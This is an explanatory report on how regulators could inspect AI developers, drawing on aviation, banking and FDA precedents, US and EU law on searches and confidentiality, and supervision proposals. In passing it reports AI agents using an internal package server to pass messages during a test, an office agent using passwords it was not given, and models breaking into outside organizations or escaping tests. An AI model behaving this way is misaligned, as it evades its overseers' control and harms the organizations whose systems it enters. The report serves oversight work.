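
Researchers therefore have to study something more frequent and assume that it is connected to disasters. The assumption is safest for the savings and loan study, where the failures were the disasters and there were enough to count. It is weaker for workplace injuries, because a company can improve its safety record by preventing falls and cut fingers without making a rare explosion any less likely. Similarly, an inspection program could reduce the number of missing signatures at an AI developer without improving the isolation of its test machines.

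Studies of ordinary harm show that companies respond to inspectors, that advance notice may change what inspectors find, and that it matters where inspectors go. At least some of this probably applies to dangerous work, but nobody knows how large the effect would be.

### Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it, and closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the removal.

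The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then spent six weeks auditing production of the 737 MAX. *The New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and that a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, failed 7 of 13. Most of these faults can't have been new, so an equally thorough audit a year earlier would probably have found many of them. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, told senators that his agency had relied too much on checking paperwork and too little on inspecting the work.

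Paper audits are especially weak at detecting that a record was never made. An auditor could still have caught this omission by starting from the rivet repair, which staff did record, and asking how anyone had reached the rivets without opening the plug. An inspector on the factory floor might have seen the open plug.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Federal Reserve examiners had already found serious faults in how it managed its risks. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had started work on an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 but had not issued it by March 2023.

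The FAA mainly missed problems, while the Federal Reserve mainly failed to act on those it had found, but each also did some of the other. In its final report, the National Transportation Safety Board criticized the FAA for not ensuring that Boeing fixed repeated problems with removing parts, some of which were already known. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew.

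An agency that can't detect faults needs more visits, better access or different inspectors. If it can detect them but doesn't act, more visits will only lengthen its list of open findings, so it needs deadlines and a rule for what happens when a company misses one. For instance, a serious fault still open after 90 days could go automatically to a senior official, who would have to order a correction or explain in writing why not.

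OpenAI's handling of the alert on 27 June 2026 resembles the bank's case more than Boeing's, because staff knew about the activity and let the test continue. An inspector at an AI developer should therefore ask early for the list of known problems, with the date someone first reported each one.

### What a visit to an AI developer could add

Inspectors can answer some questions about an AI company only by visiting its premises, even though it has no production line to inspect. Under EU law, officials would usually need the developer's consent to visit when investigating a question about a model.

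| Question | What officials can read remotely | What a visit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | Lists of accounts, access logs | Ways in that the lists leave out, such as an unlocked machine or a shared password |
| Are test environments isolated? | Network plans and settings | A live attempt to get out |
| Do staff follow the procedures? | Sign-offs, messages, training records | How people work when nobody has prepared a presentation |
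| What worries the staff? | Written reports, tips from whistleblowers | Conversations in private with people the inspector chose |
| How much computing power is there? | Bills, electricity use, the provider's records | A count of the chips |

The inspector can start with the list of people with access to the model weights and pick a few names at random. Each person shows, at their own desk, what they can open and whether they could copy it to another device. The inspector should also pick a few people who are not on the list, because finding that one of them has access would be more serious. Former employees and contractors are worth checking too, because a company may delete someone's main account on the day they leave but forget an automated program that still runs with their password.

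**Test environments.** A diagram can show a test environment's network as sealed long after an engineer has opened a path through it to fix an urgent problem. The inspector can ask a technician to try to contact an outside server that the regulator controls from a test machine. If the attempt succeeds, the regulator's server records it, and the developer can't edit that record. The inspector should repeat the attempt through every internal service the machine can reach, since OpenAI's agents had used an internal package server to exchange messages. An official with enough remote access could do some of this from elsewhere, but would have to trust the developer about which machine they were connected to.

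An inspector can speak to staff more privately in person than on a video call, where the inspector can't tell who else is in the room or whether the employee's computer is recording. In person, the inspector can also choose the room and the people to interview, including junior staff who run the tests. Questions about particular events, such as "When did you last want to stop a test, and what happened?", work better than questions about culture, such as "Do you feel able to raise concerns?", because they are harder to answer with a slogan. In a team of six, managers may guess who spoke from what the inspector asks next, so it is safer to interview all six.

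A surprise visit to an AI developer is less useful than one to a drug factory if the company can change a setting or delete a file while the inspectors wait at reception. Officials with the power to order a company to preserve data should serve the order as they arrive, or just before. Inspectors can also make surprise checks remotely, for example by asking an engineer to join a call within the hour and share a screen. These checks take little effort, so the regulator can do them often.

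#### Visiting a data center

Most AI training and testing takes place in data centers, which often belong to a cloud company and may be hundreds of miles from the developer's offices. Regulators can learn a good deal remotely. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies' billing and operating records already show which chips a customer used, for how long and with how much power. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat.

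Software can also be used to infer what the machines are doing. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. At that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could still be false alarms if AI training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs were AI training, and the software was wrong 5 percent of the time about both kinds, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against a customer who deliberately disguises the work.

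An inspector can count the chips, note their type and compare serial numbers with the purchase records. The number and type of chips limit how much computing the site can do. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and training might use 40 percent of that. A site with 10,000 of them would then perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, and would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. If the developer claimed to have trained such a model there in a month, the inspector would know the claim was wrong. The limit applies only to that site, though, and a developer may spread one training run over several.

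The inspector can also check the physical security around the weights, such as who has keys and whether a technician can remove a drive unnoticed. They can trace the cables that connect a supposedly isolated group of machines to the rest of the site. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, so the inspector has to go back to the logs to learn what it is doing.

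## Legal limits on inspection and the protection of secrets

A developer's lawyers will probably object before an inspector can try the test machines at its laboratory. In the United States, their strongest objections are constitutional, because even Congress can't authorize an unreasonable search. In the EU, they would rely mainly on a line of competition-law cases about how the Commission may search a company's offices.

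### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a routine citywide check. If an owner doesn't consent, officials have to go through a warrant procedure to enter the parts of a business that are closed to the public. Without that requirement, the inspector alone would decide whom to search.

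The warrant is fairly easy to get. In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the work areas of an electrical and plumbing company in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, turned the inspector away for lack of a warrant. The Court took his side in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), but it let the agency get a warrant without showing that he was probably breaking the law. The agency could instead show a judge that it had picked the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry in an area. The judge could issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the visit could still be a surprise.

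A federal inspectorate for AI could meet this standard with a schedule, for example by visiting each developer once a quarter on a random date. If a judge checked each visit against the schedule, that would also give some protection to companies that fear officials are singling them out, as Anthropic does. The warrant would have to describe the records with some care. The Court rejected the safety agency's claim that its inspectors needed no warrant to read any records "directly related to the purpose of the inspection".

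### Closely regulated industries

Inspectors can do without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries, where owners know from the start that officials will be checking on them. In November 1982 five plainclothes police officers walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn. They asked for his license and for the record of vehicles and parts that New York law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers checked serial numbers in the yard against a police computer and found stolen cars. The Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

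- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work;
- the statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners what inspections to expect and by limiting their time, place and scope.

Junkyards met the condition of necessity because stolen parts pass through them quickly, so inspectors have to come often and unannounced.

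The exception has since become harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked arrest on the spot and up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down this rule by five votes to four because owners had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before they faced a penalty. Giving owners that chance places little burden on police. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, which is usually a simple form and requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, and can guard the register if the owner seems likely to tamper with it before a hearing.

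Los Angeles argued that hotels fell under the exception for closely regulated industries. The Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards) and that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous". Rory Little concludes in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the ruling appears to restrict the exception more generally. Drug making isn't one of the four, but lower courts have generally let the FDA inspect drug makers without warrants under the same exception.

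### Testing a law for AI developers

Suppose Congress lets a federal inspectorate enter a company's laboratories without notice or a warrant if the company trains models with more than 10^26 operations. Inspectors can examine the test machines, the security of the weights and a list of records that the law requires. A company that refuses must pay a large fine. One developer turns the inspectors away and challenges the law.

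The government would have to show that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry, although it was barely regulated until recently. It would probably cite *Donovan v. Dewey*, a 1981 case about a stone quarry, in which the Court held that the test is how pervasive and regular the regulation is, not how old it is. The Court observed that if age were decisive, inspectors could never enter without a warrant in a new industry with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power. The government would argue that frontier AI is another such industry, and could cite the models that broke into outside organizations in 2026.

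The developer would answer that most of what its models do is harmless, and that in *Patel* the Court rejected the same kind of argument about hotels because criminals can misuse almost any business. It would also say that state AI laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. Junkyards and mines, by contrast, had licenses, compulsory records or regular visits. An inspection power alone can't easily make AI development closely regulated, since the Court thought Los Angeles wise not to argue that its inspection rule did so for hotels. Congress could partly fill the gap by combining the inspection power with licensing, compulsory test records and safety standards in one statute, much as New York had done for junkyards.

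If the government got past that stage, it could easily show a substantial interest, but it would have more trouble showing that warrantless inspections are necessary. It could argue that inspectors must arrive unannounced because an engineer can close an unauthorized internet connection or delete a log in seconds. But Los Angeles made nearly the same argument about hotel registers, and the Court answered that officers could get a warrant in secret or guard the evidence. At an AI developer, an order to preserve logs could protect some of the evidence. With ten developers and four visits to each a year, the inspectorate would need at most 40 warrants annually, which would add little to the courts' work.

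Whether the statute can replace a warrant depends on how Congress drafts it. The Los Angeles rule failed because police could search any hotel as often as they liked. The mining law, by contrast, required at least four inspections a year. An AI law would probably be upheld if it fixed the number of visits, listed the rooms and records open to inspection, and limited visits to working hours.

I expect the case would be close, so a cautious drafter would include a warrant procedure. This would take inspectors a few hours and remove the best ground for a lawsuit that might hold up the whole program for years. Even a valid scheme without warrants might not let inspectors enter by force. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress has broad power to design inspections of liquor dealers, but it disapproved of the search because the statute punished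 refusal and did not authorize forcible entry without a warrant.

Congress could also make inspection a condition of selling a model. In *See*, the Court did not question licensing programs that require an inspection before a company markets a product.

State officials may face stricter limits. New York's highest court declined to follow *New York v. Burger* in 1992, rejecting the closely regulated exception under the state constitution. The state's new AI office would therefore probably need warrants even if the legislature gave it a right of entry.

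### Documents and self-incrimination

Companies have much weaker grounds for refusing when officials only want documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co*, the FTC had told salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that such a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing, and may act out of "nothing more than official curiosity". A company that finds a demand excessive must first ask the agency to narrow it, which is why recipients of FTC demands begin by negotiating. The company can still have a judge review an administrative subpoena before it faces penalties for refusing.

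One of the salt producers warned that the FTC might next require carmakers to file automobiles as "reports". The Court thought the limits on the FTC's power to demand reports would stop it well short of that. A developer could cite this passage if an agency that can only demand reports asked for a copy of its weights, since the weights, like the cars, are the product.

The Fifth Amendment protects people, but not companies, from having to testify against themselves. Employees who hold a company's papers can't refuse to produce them either, even if doing so would incriminate them personally. Randy Braswell tried to refuse when a grand jury demanded the books of two small companies he ran. He argued only that handing them over would amount to testimony against himself, not that their contents were protected. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) because he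 held the records as the companies' agent. Prosecutors may not, however, use the fact that he handed them over as evidence against him. U.S. Department of Justice (2019) quotes a district court that applied the same rule to limited liability companies.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the rule covers former employees, such as an engineer who resigns and takes test logs home on a laptop, according to *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025). People keep the privilege when officials question them. In the invented case of build 118, a member of the release committee would have to produce the sign-off record but could refuse to explain it under oath if the answer might lead to their prosecution.

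American companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. Since the Supreme Court's *Upjohn* decision in 1981, this protection has covered what employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation, but not the underlying facts. If a developer's lawyers interviewed the staff who had let a suspicious test continue, officials couldn't normally demand the interview notes, but they could still demand the alert and the staff's messages from that night, and question the same people.

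### What a company may refuse in the EU

The court clause in Article 75a reads like a summary of two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. Both concerned suspected cartels, but they rest on general principles of EU law, so judges would probably apply them to AI inspections too.

In January 1987 the German chemical company Hoechst refused to admit European Commission officials who were looking for evidence of price-fixing in plastics. In its *Hoechst* judgment of 1989, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission may not intrude on a company arbitrarily or disproportionately, and that it must respect national safeguards when using force. National judges may review the planned coercion but not the need for the inspection. In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the Court held that the Commission must explain to the judge its grounds for suspicion, the seriousness of the suspected infringement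 and the company's part in it, but doesn't have to hand over its file.

In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Article 75a gives the judge almost exactly this role. In the office agent case, an Irish judge could ask why officials suspect the agent of misusing passwords and how the developer is involved. A short summary of the customers' complaints would probably be enough. The judge could not refuse on the ground that a written request would have worked as well. The developer would have to make that argument in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, most likely after the inspectors had left.

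The Commission also has to keep to the subject it states. In March 2011 it inspected the German railway company Deutsche Bahn over the prices it charged for electricity to run trains. Before the visit, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion concerning freight terminals, and they came back with documents about the terminals too. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court annulled the later inspection decisions that followed from those documents. Inspectors may follow up something they come across by chance, but officials may not send them in with a hidden second subject. (The Court also held that EU law doesn't itself require a warrant in advance, provided that judges can fully review the inspection afterwards.)

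This rule matters for AI because Article 75a allows officials to enter premises only to inspect systems. Officials who mainly want to know how a developer trained its model might announce an inspection of the agent and read the training records while they are there. If a briefing note showed that they had planned this, a court might annul any decision based on those records. They would do better to explain openly why they need the records, for instance to find out whether the agent's behavior comes from the model or from the product's settings. Article 75a also allows officials to use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, so they couldn't pass a sales contract to colleagues who enforce competition law.

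A company in the EU has a limited right not to incriminate itself. Under *Orkem* (1989), it must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if these help to prove that it broke the law, but it may refuse a question that would force it to admit the infringement. An official could therefore require an AI developer to say in how many tests its model used a password it had not been given, but could not insist on an answer to "Did you fail to assess systemic risk?" This limit hinders inspectors little, because the answer to the factual question is better evidence.

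EU law protects a company's communications with lawyers only if they concern its defense and the lawyers are independent and entitled to practice in an EU country. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court refused to protect emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer, because an employee is not independent enough of the employer. A Californian developer may therefore have to show the Commission its legal department's memos, even though they would be privileged at home. The same could apply to advice from its American law firm. A careful company would hire outside lawyers qualified in the EU to run any internal investigation that matters there.

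### Free speech

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that it restricts speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that the First Amendment gives AI tools some protection. On this view, requiring approval for models, as the FDA does for drugs, would resemble a prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it.

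Courts haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that it does at that stage of a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI's chatbots. Even if output is speech, the free-speech argument concerns approval before release. An inspector who checks whether a test machine can reach the internet is examining the company's conduct, and could make the same check at a company whose software produces no text.

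Compulsory disclosure is a closer question, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts fairly readily uphold requirements to state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, but they are stricter about requirements to state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state probably could not make social networks report how they define hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same court objected to a law that made online companies assess whether their products might expose children to harmful material. California would have kept those assessments confidential, but the court saw no reason why confidentiality should exempt the duty to write them from the First Amendment.

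AI developers have started to bring similar cases. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compels speech and takes trade secrets. A developer could also challenge SB 53's duty to assess catastrophic risks by arguing that it requires developers to express opinions. California would reply that the chance of a model escaping from a test is an engineering matter, whereas the law in *NetChoice* required companies to judge what children should read.

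The First Amendment objection is weakest when inspectors read records that already exist. Handing over a log of a test run or a list of people with access to the weights doesn't require the company to say anything new. Lawmakers worried about the objection could therefore give officials access to working records and require companies to write fewer statements about risk.

### Protecting what inspectors see

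A regulator's own security matters more as its inspectors gain access to more information. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency announced a cyberattack in which hackers obtained documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. Some later appeared online, partly in altered form. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency disclosed that intruders had read staff emails containing sensitive information about the finances of banks it supervises. An AI regulator would be at least as attractive to hackers as these two agencies.

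| Material | Harm if it leaks | Safer way to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Thieves can run the model, train its safeguards away and copy it without limit | Test it on the developer's machines and take no copy |
| Source code and training methods | Rivals save years of research, and hackers look for flaws | Read it on site and take short extracts |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | The results may include a working cyberattack or steps towards a weapon | Let a few vetted specialists read the outputs and give everyone else the scores |

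The European Commission's rules on access to weights don't require a copy to leave the building, and for most tests it shouldn't. A secured room on the developer's premises can have a connection too slow to steal a model through. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills a terabyte. An intruder could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, but an inspector could still send a written report in seconds.

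A slow connection doesn't protect short pieces of information. Instructions for a cyberattack can fit on a page, which someone can photograph or remember, so it matters more who is given access. Before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must assess whether the expert has proper information-security procedures or can use someone else's, and the expert must follow such procedures throughout the appointment. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities must also request only data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it.

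The Act already requires inspectors to read documents on site in one situation. When a police force develops its own high-risk AI system, the technical file stays on the force's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. Lawmakers could apply a similar rule to foundation-model developers' most sensitive documents.

Reading files on site has drawbacks for inspectors. The company may be able to see which files they open, and inspectors who leave without copies may struggle to prove later what they read. They could record the hash of each important file before leaving. If the case reached court, the company would then have to produce a file with the same hash.

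Ordinary documents are harder to contain. Companies normally send them to the Commission electronically, so copies build up on its servers. When outside experts help the AI Office monitor a system, the Office must also share their findings with the relevant national authorities under Article 75a, so a leak from any one of these bodies could expose a company's secrets.

### Who may see the Commission's file

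A regulator may also have to disclose secrets on purpose. A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may belong to other companies.

Suppose the Commission sends the developer of the office agent its preliminary findings. The findings rely on logs from a bank that used the agent, and on results from a rival developer that had run the same tests on its own product. The developer can ask for access to the file, and under the European Commission's implementing regulation it then receives every document the findings mention, with the bank's and the rival's secrets blacked out.

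The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see more of the file than the developer. They may read the documents without redactions, except for internal and confidential papers of the Commission and other authorities. The developer must give the Commission their names in advance. They must not be employees of the developer or tell it what the documents contain. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the material at its premises, or give them redacted access instead to avoid a disproportionate delay.

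This lets someone on the developer's side check the evidence without showing a rival's methods to the developer's engineers. It works less well when only an engineer would notice a mistake, for example if the bank's logs counted each automatic retry as a separate attempt to use a password. The advisers have one week from receiving access to ask for a version that the developer may see, or for permission to bring in another outside expert. That is very little time to find such a mistake in a large file. The Commission grants these requests only in exceptional cases, when the developer couldn't otherwise defend itself properly.

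An adviser who goes to work for the developer or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. They must still keep the contents secret, but they may remember what they read. In exceptional circumstances the Commission may therefore withhold a document even from the advisers, if disclosure would probably harm its supplier more than it would help the defense. This exception might apply to a document describing a rival's training methods.

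The Commission can require the bank and the rival to justify each claim of confidentiality, provide a redacted version and briefly describe what they have redacted. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. If it rejects a claim, they have a week to object before it can order disclosure. Anyone who supplied documents voluntarily is treated as having agreed that the company under investigation may get access to them under these rules. If an employee sends the Commission internal messages, the employer's outside lawyers may therefore eventually read them.

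## Should AI regulators have inspection powers like the FDA's?

People who call for an "FDA for AI" often want two powers that a government could adopt separately. One would let officials inspect a developer by reading its records and logs, questioning its staff and visiting its premises. The other would let them forbid the release of a model until they had approved it. The FDA has both powers over the riskiest medical devices, so proposals modeled on it tend to combine them, and critics of approval often reject inspection too.

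### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop made a detailed early case for both powers in *Safe before sale* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. After 20 interviews, including six with experts on medical software regulation and three with leading AI labs, they concluded that foundation models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of devices, more novel, and potentially as harmful.

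Their main argument is about timing. A risk can arise at one point in a model's development and spread at another. For example, a model may learn during training to write code that helps criminals steal passwords, and that ability may then reach the criminals through a chatbot, another company's product or a leaked copy of the model. A regulator who examines only the finished product arrives after the developer has made the choices that created the risk. Stein and Dunlop would therefore involve regulators at four stages:

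- **Training:** developers would tell the regulator about large training runs and document their data, much as a device maker documents its design under its quality system.
- **Release:** developers would submit their own tests and outside audits, and the regulator would decide whether they could release the model.
- **Use in other products:** if a company wanted to use the model somewhere critical, such as in an energy system, the regulator for that industry would have to approve it.
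- **After release:** developers would report incidents and near misses. Officials could check quality-system documents and logs, demand new evidence and inspect on or off site.

Supporters want inspections mainly because developers know much more about their models than governments do. Officials would also learn from what they read and could gradually replace loose requirements with precise ones.

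Stein and Dunlop somewhat overstate how freely the FDA, the model they are copying, inspects companies. They write that it can inspect drug companies' data, processes and systems "at will", but the law bars investigators from inspecting most financial and personnel data, and in 2023 investigators also still did not read device makers' internal audits. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that their sample was small and that many of their interviewees may strongly favor an FDA model.

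The EU has since adopted much of the proposal, but not approval before release.

| Proposal in 2023 | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Partly: developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the computing threshold for systemic risk |
| Records of models and training data | Yes, with exemptions for some open-source models |
| A quality system | Expressly for high-risk AI systems only, from December 2027 at the earliest |
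| Power to demand documents and further evidence | Yes |
| Inspections on site | For AI systems only, and only within the EU |
| Reports of incidents | Serious incidents, for models with systemic risk |
| Approval before release | No, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

### The argument for supervision

Wills would start from banking regulation instead of medical regulation. A fixed rule might require every developer to test its models on a set list of hacking tasks. Within a year, the best models may solve all of them, and the list would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Changing the rule could take another year, but a bank-style supervisor could ask for a harder test the following week.

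This flexibility gives officials a lot of discretion, so Wills sets a demanding test for supervision in a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. He argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, if supervision could achieve it, and if the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The technology changes too fast for rigid rules, and the liability system may deal poorly with society-wide harm. Many of the worst risks are also still speculative, which makes it attractive to watch closely now and intervene later if necessary.

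Supervisors could begin by passing on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Wills points out that governments already supervise complex industries where companies know more than officials do, such as aviation and nuclear power. This is decent evidence that supervision is workable, but not that it is the only approach that would work, which is the hardest of his three conditions to meet.

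Michael Bennett builds on this argument and asks why banks and nuclear plants get regulators who watch individual companies continuously, while most industries get periodic inspections. He answers that companies learn to game predictable reports, and that large banks and reactors are too complex for an occasional visitor to understand and can become unsafe between visits. He thinks AI developers are unusually complex too, and that AI may change even faster than banking or nuclear power. He is less sure that gaming is a special concern in AI, though he sees strong financial incentives for it. The most serious dangers may come from models that a developer uses for its own research, and a regulator who waits for each product launch could miss them.

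Continuous supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where an accident would do great harm and there are few companies to supervise. Bennett counts 54 nuclear plants in the United States, eight bank groups under the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision, and between three and six American frontier AI companies. He assumes that AI risks are severe, and he warns that politics, as well as good design, may have shaped the regimes for banks and reactors.

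Regulators can supervise a company continuously without being permanently based there. Bennett expects AI supervisors to work mostly remotely, as some bank supervisors do, and to visit when they need to examine a model's weights closely. He thinks it matters more that the same people follow one company long enough to know which of its reports to doubt.

### Examiners inside the company

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal law based on a similar idea. The law would cover only a handful of well-funded developers and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. States could still set stricter rules.

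In *The Frontier Scenario*, the group shows how the plan might work over a fictional year at a company called Unicorn AI. The law applies to Unicorn once its computing power and spending cross fixed thresholds, without any official selecting it. Unicorn files a safety framework within 60 days. A standing team of 10 to 12 federal examiners then starts work at the company.

The examiners see internal test results, reports by staff who have tried to make the models misbehave, and records of who raised which concern with whom. They don't approve research or take part in product decisions. In the story's example, they might notice that an internal test now takes two weeks instead of six. The test report might look the same, but someone who knows the company would ask what staff had left out.

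A separate team from a national laboratory tests the models. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it starts using a new model internally, and the testers then have 30 days to examine a version without safeguards. If they find nothing, the company can go ahead. In the story, they find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn had found in its own tests. The lead examiner gives Unicorn seven days to respond, and the company's own framework requires it to suspend internal use while it fixes the problem.

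Unicorn also reports every quarter how much of its AI research it has automated, and the examiners file their own estimate. A large difference would suggest that the company is hiding something or that the examiners have lost track of its automation. The comparison takes little effort, but it works only if neither side sees the other's figure first.

The scenario is fictional, so it can't show that the plan would succeed. In it, Unicorn cooperates, and its examiners usually know about a change before the company reports it. At a real developer with thousands of staff, a dozen examiners would miss a great deal, and the company would decide much of what they saw first.

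### Inspecting a company and blocking a model

AI developers disagree about whether officials should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts compulsory testing of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the center could only recommend changes. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests, according to Khan (2026) in a commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

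| Proposal | What officials would examine | Could they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Records, premises and test results | Yes, every covered model would need approval |
| Wills | Records, meetings and staff | Yes, at the supervisors' discretion |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Records continuously, and models before use | Yes, during a timed review, under the company's own framework or by emergency order |
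| OpenAI | Models before release | No |
| Anthropic | Models before release | Yes, if the model fails |

Khan argues that OpenAI's version would be weakest when it was needed most. A test that can't stop a release still produces information, and a company that ignores a warning may have to pay for the harm later, but neither the information nor the payment can undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse, because more models go out untested when the testers are busier.

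An inspector without a veto also has less influence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the FDA's system as "approval regulation", in which the company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide what the company may do next. Drug companies run the tests the FDA wants because they need its approval, and they try to stay on good terms with it because they will soon need approval for the next drug.

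This influence fades once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. So regulators still need to inspect after approval.

Governments can also give inspectors some of this influence without approving individual models, by letting companies sell only if they cooperate with inspections, as American law does for drugs and devices. Officials would then only have to decide whether the company had let them in and answered their questions, which is much easier than deciding whether its model is safe.

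Carpenter and Ezell note that American regulators at first had no power to block most drugs before sale. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let officials inspect products on the market and remove them, and a 1938 act added review before sale. This history gives some support to inspecting AI developers first and considering approval later. It isn't a perfect precedent, because the early inspections concerned goods on sale, and the power to inspect factories came in the same act as review before sale. Carpenter and Ezell also see a danger in learning from accidents step by step, because the world might not recover from one.

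### Objections that mainly concern approval

#### A model has no defined use

A company that wants to sell a drug applies to sell a particular molecule for a particular disease. Researchers know many of the ways it could go wrong, such as by damaging the liver, and can measure how often it does. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that foundation models are as clearly defined or their risks as well understood. People use them for almost anything, and nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely each one is. After a model is approved, another company may also train it further or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs fresh approval.

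The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* makes a similar criticism, based on a meeting of doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and former officials. It finds that the FDA's methods suit finished applications best, because officials can check whether a product works safely for its stated purpose. For the underlying models, it suggests looking to financial regulation instead.

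The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes dividing the work. A foundation model regulator would deal with risks that are the same everywhere, such as help with cyberattacks, and a medical regulator would deal with misdiagnosis. This narrows the problem, but someone still has to decide which general risks to test for.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue instead, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends the same approach because a system's capabilities depend on the tools and computing power around the model as well as on the model.

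This answer works much better for inspection than for approval. An inspector can visit a company every quarter without deciding what counts as a new model, which an official who approves models has to decide each time. The AI Now group, whose members didn't agree on everything, also supported record-keeping much more strongly than approval of foundation models. It wanted developers to document their models, partly because written records help enforcement agencies in later investigations.

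If a developer publishes its model's weights, other people can alter the model on their own machines, and inspecting the developer will not reveal those changes. The number of companies worth inspecting may also grow as training gets cheaper.

#### There are no agreed tests

Khan objects that there is no accepted way to measure much of what officials would assess, including loss of control and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's plan also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. Khan warns that definitions can take years, citing a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

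This is a serious problem for an official who has to approve or reject a model, because a developer whose model fails will ask what standard it failed, and a court may ask too. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes starting with exploratory evidence and light requirements, then setting firm thresholds as tests improve. Until then, approval might mean little more than that the developer had submitted its documents.

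Bennett draws the opposite conclusion from the lack of standards. He argues that if nobody yet knows how to measure safety, a regulator needs people who can exercise judgment, because a rulebook would be mostly guesswork.

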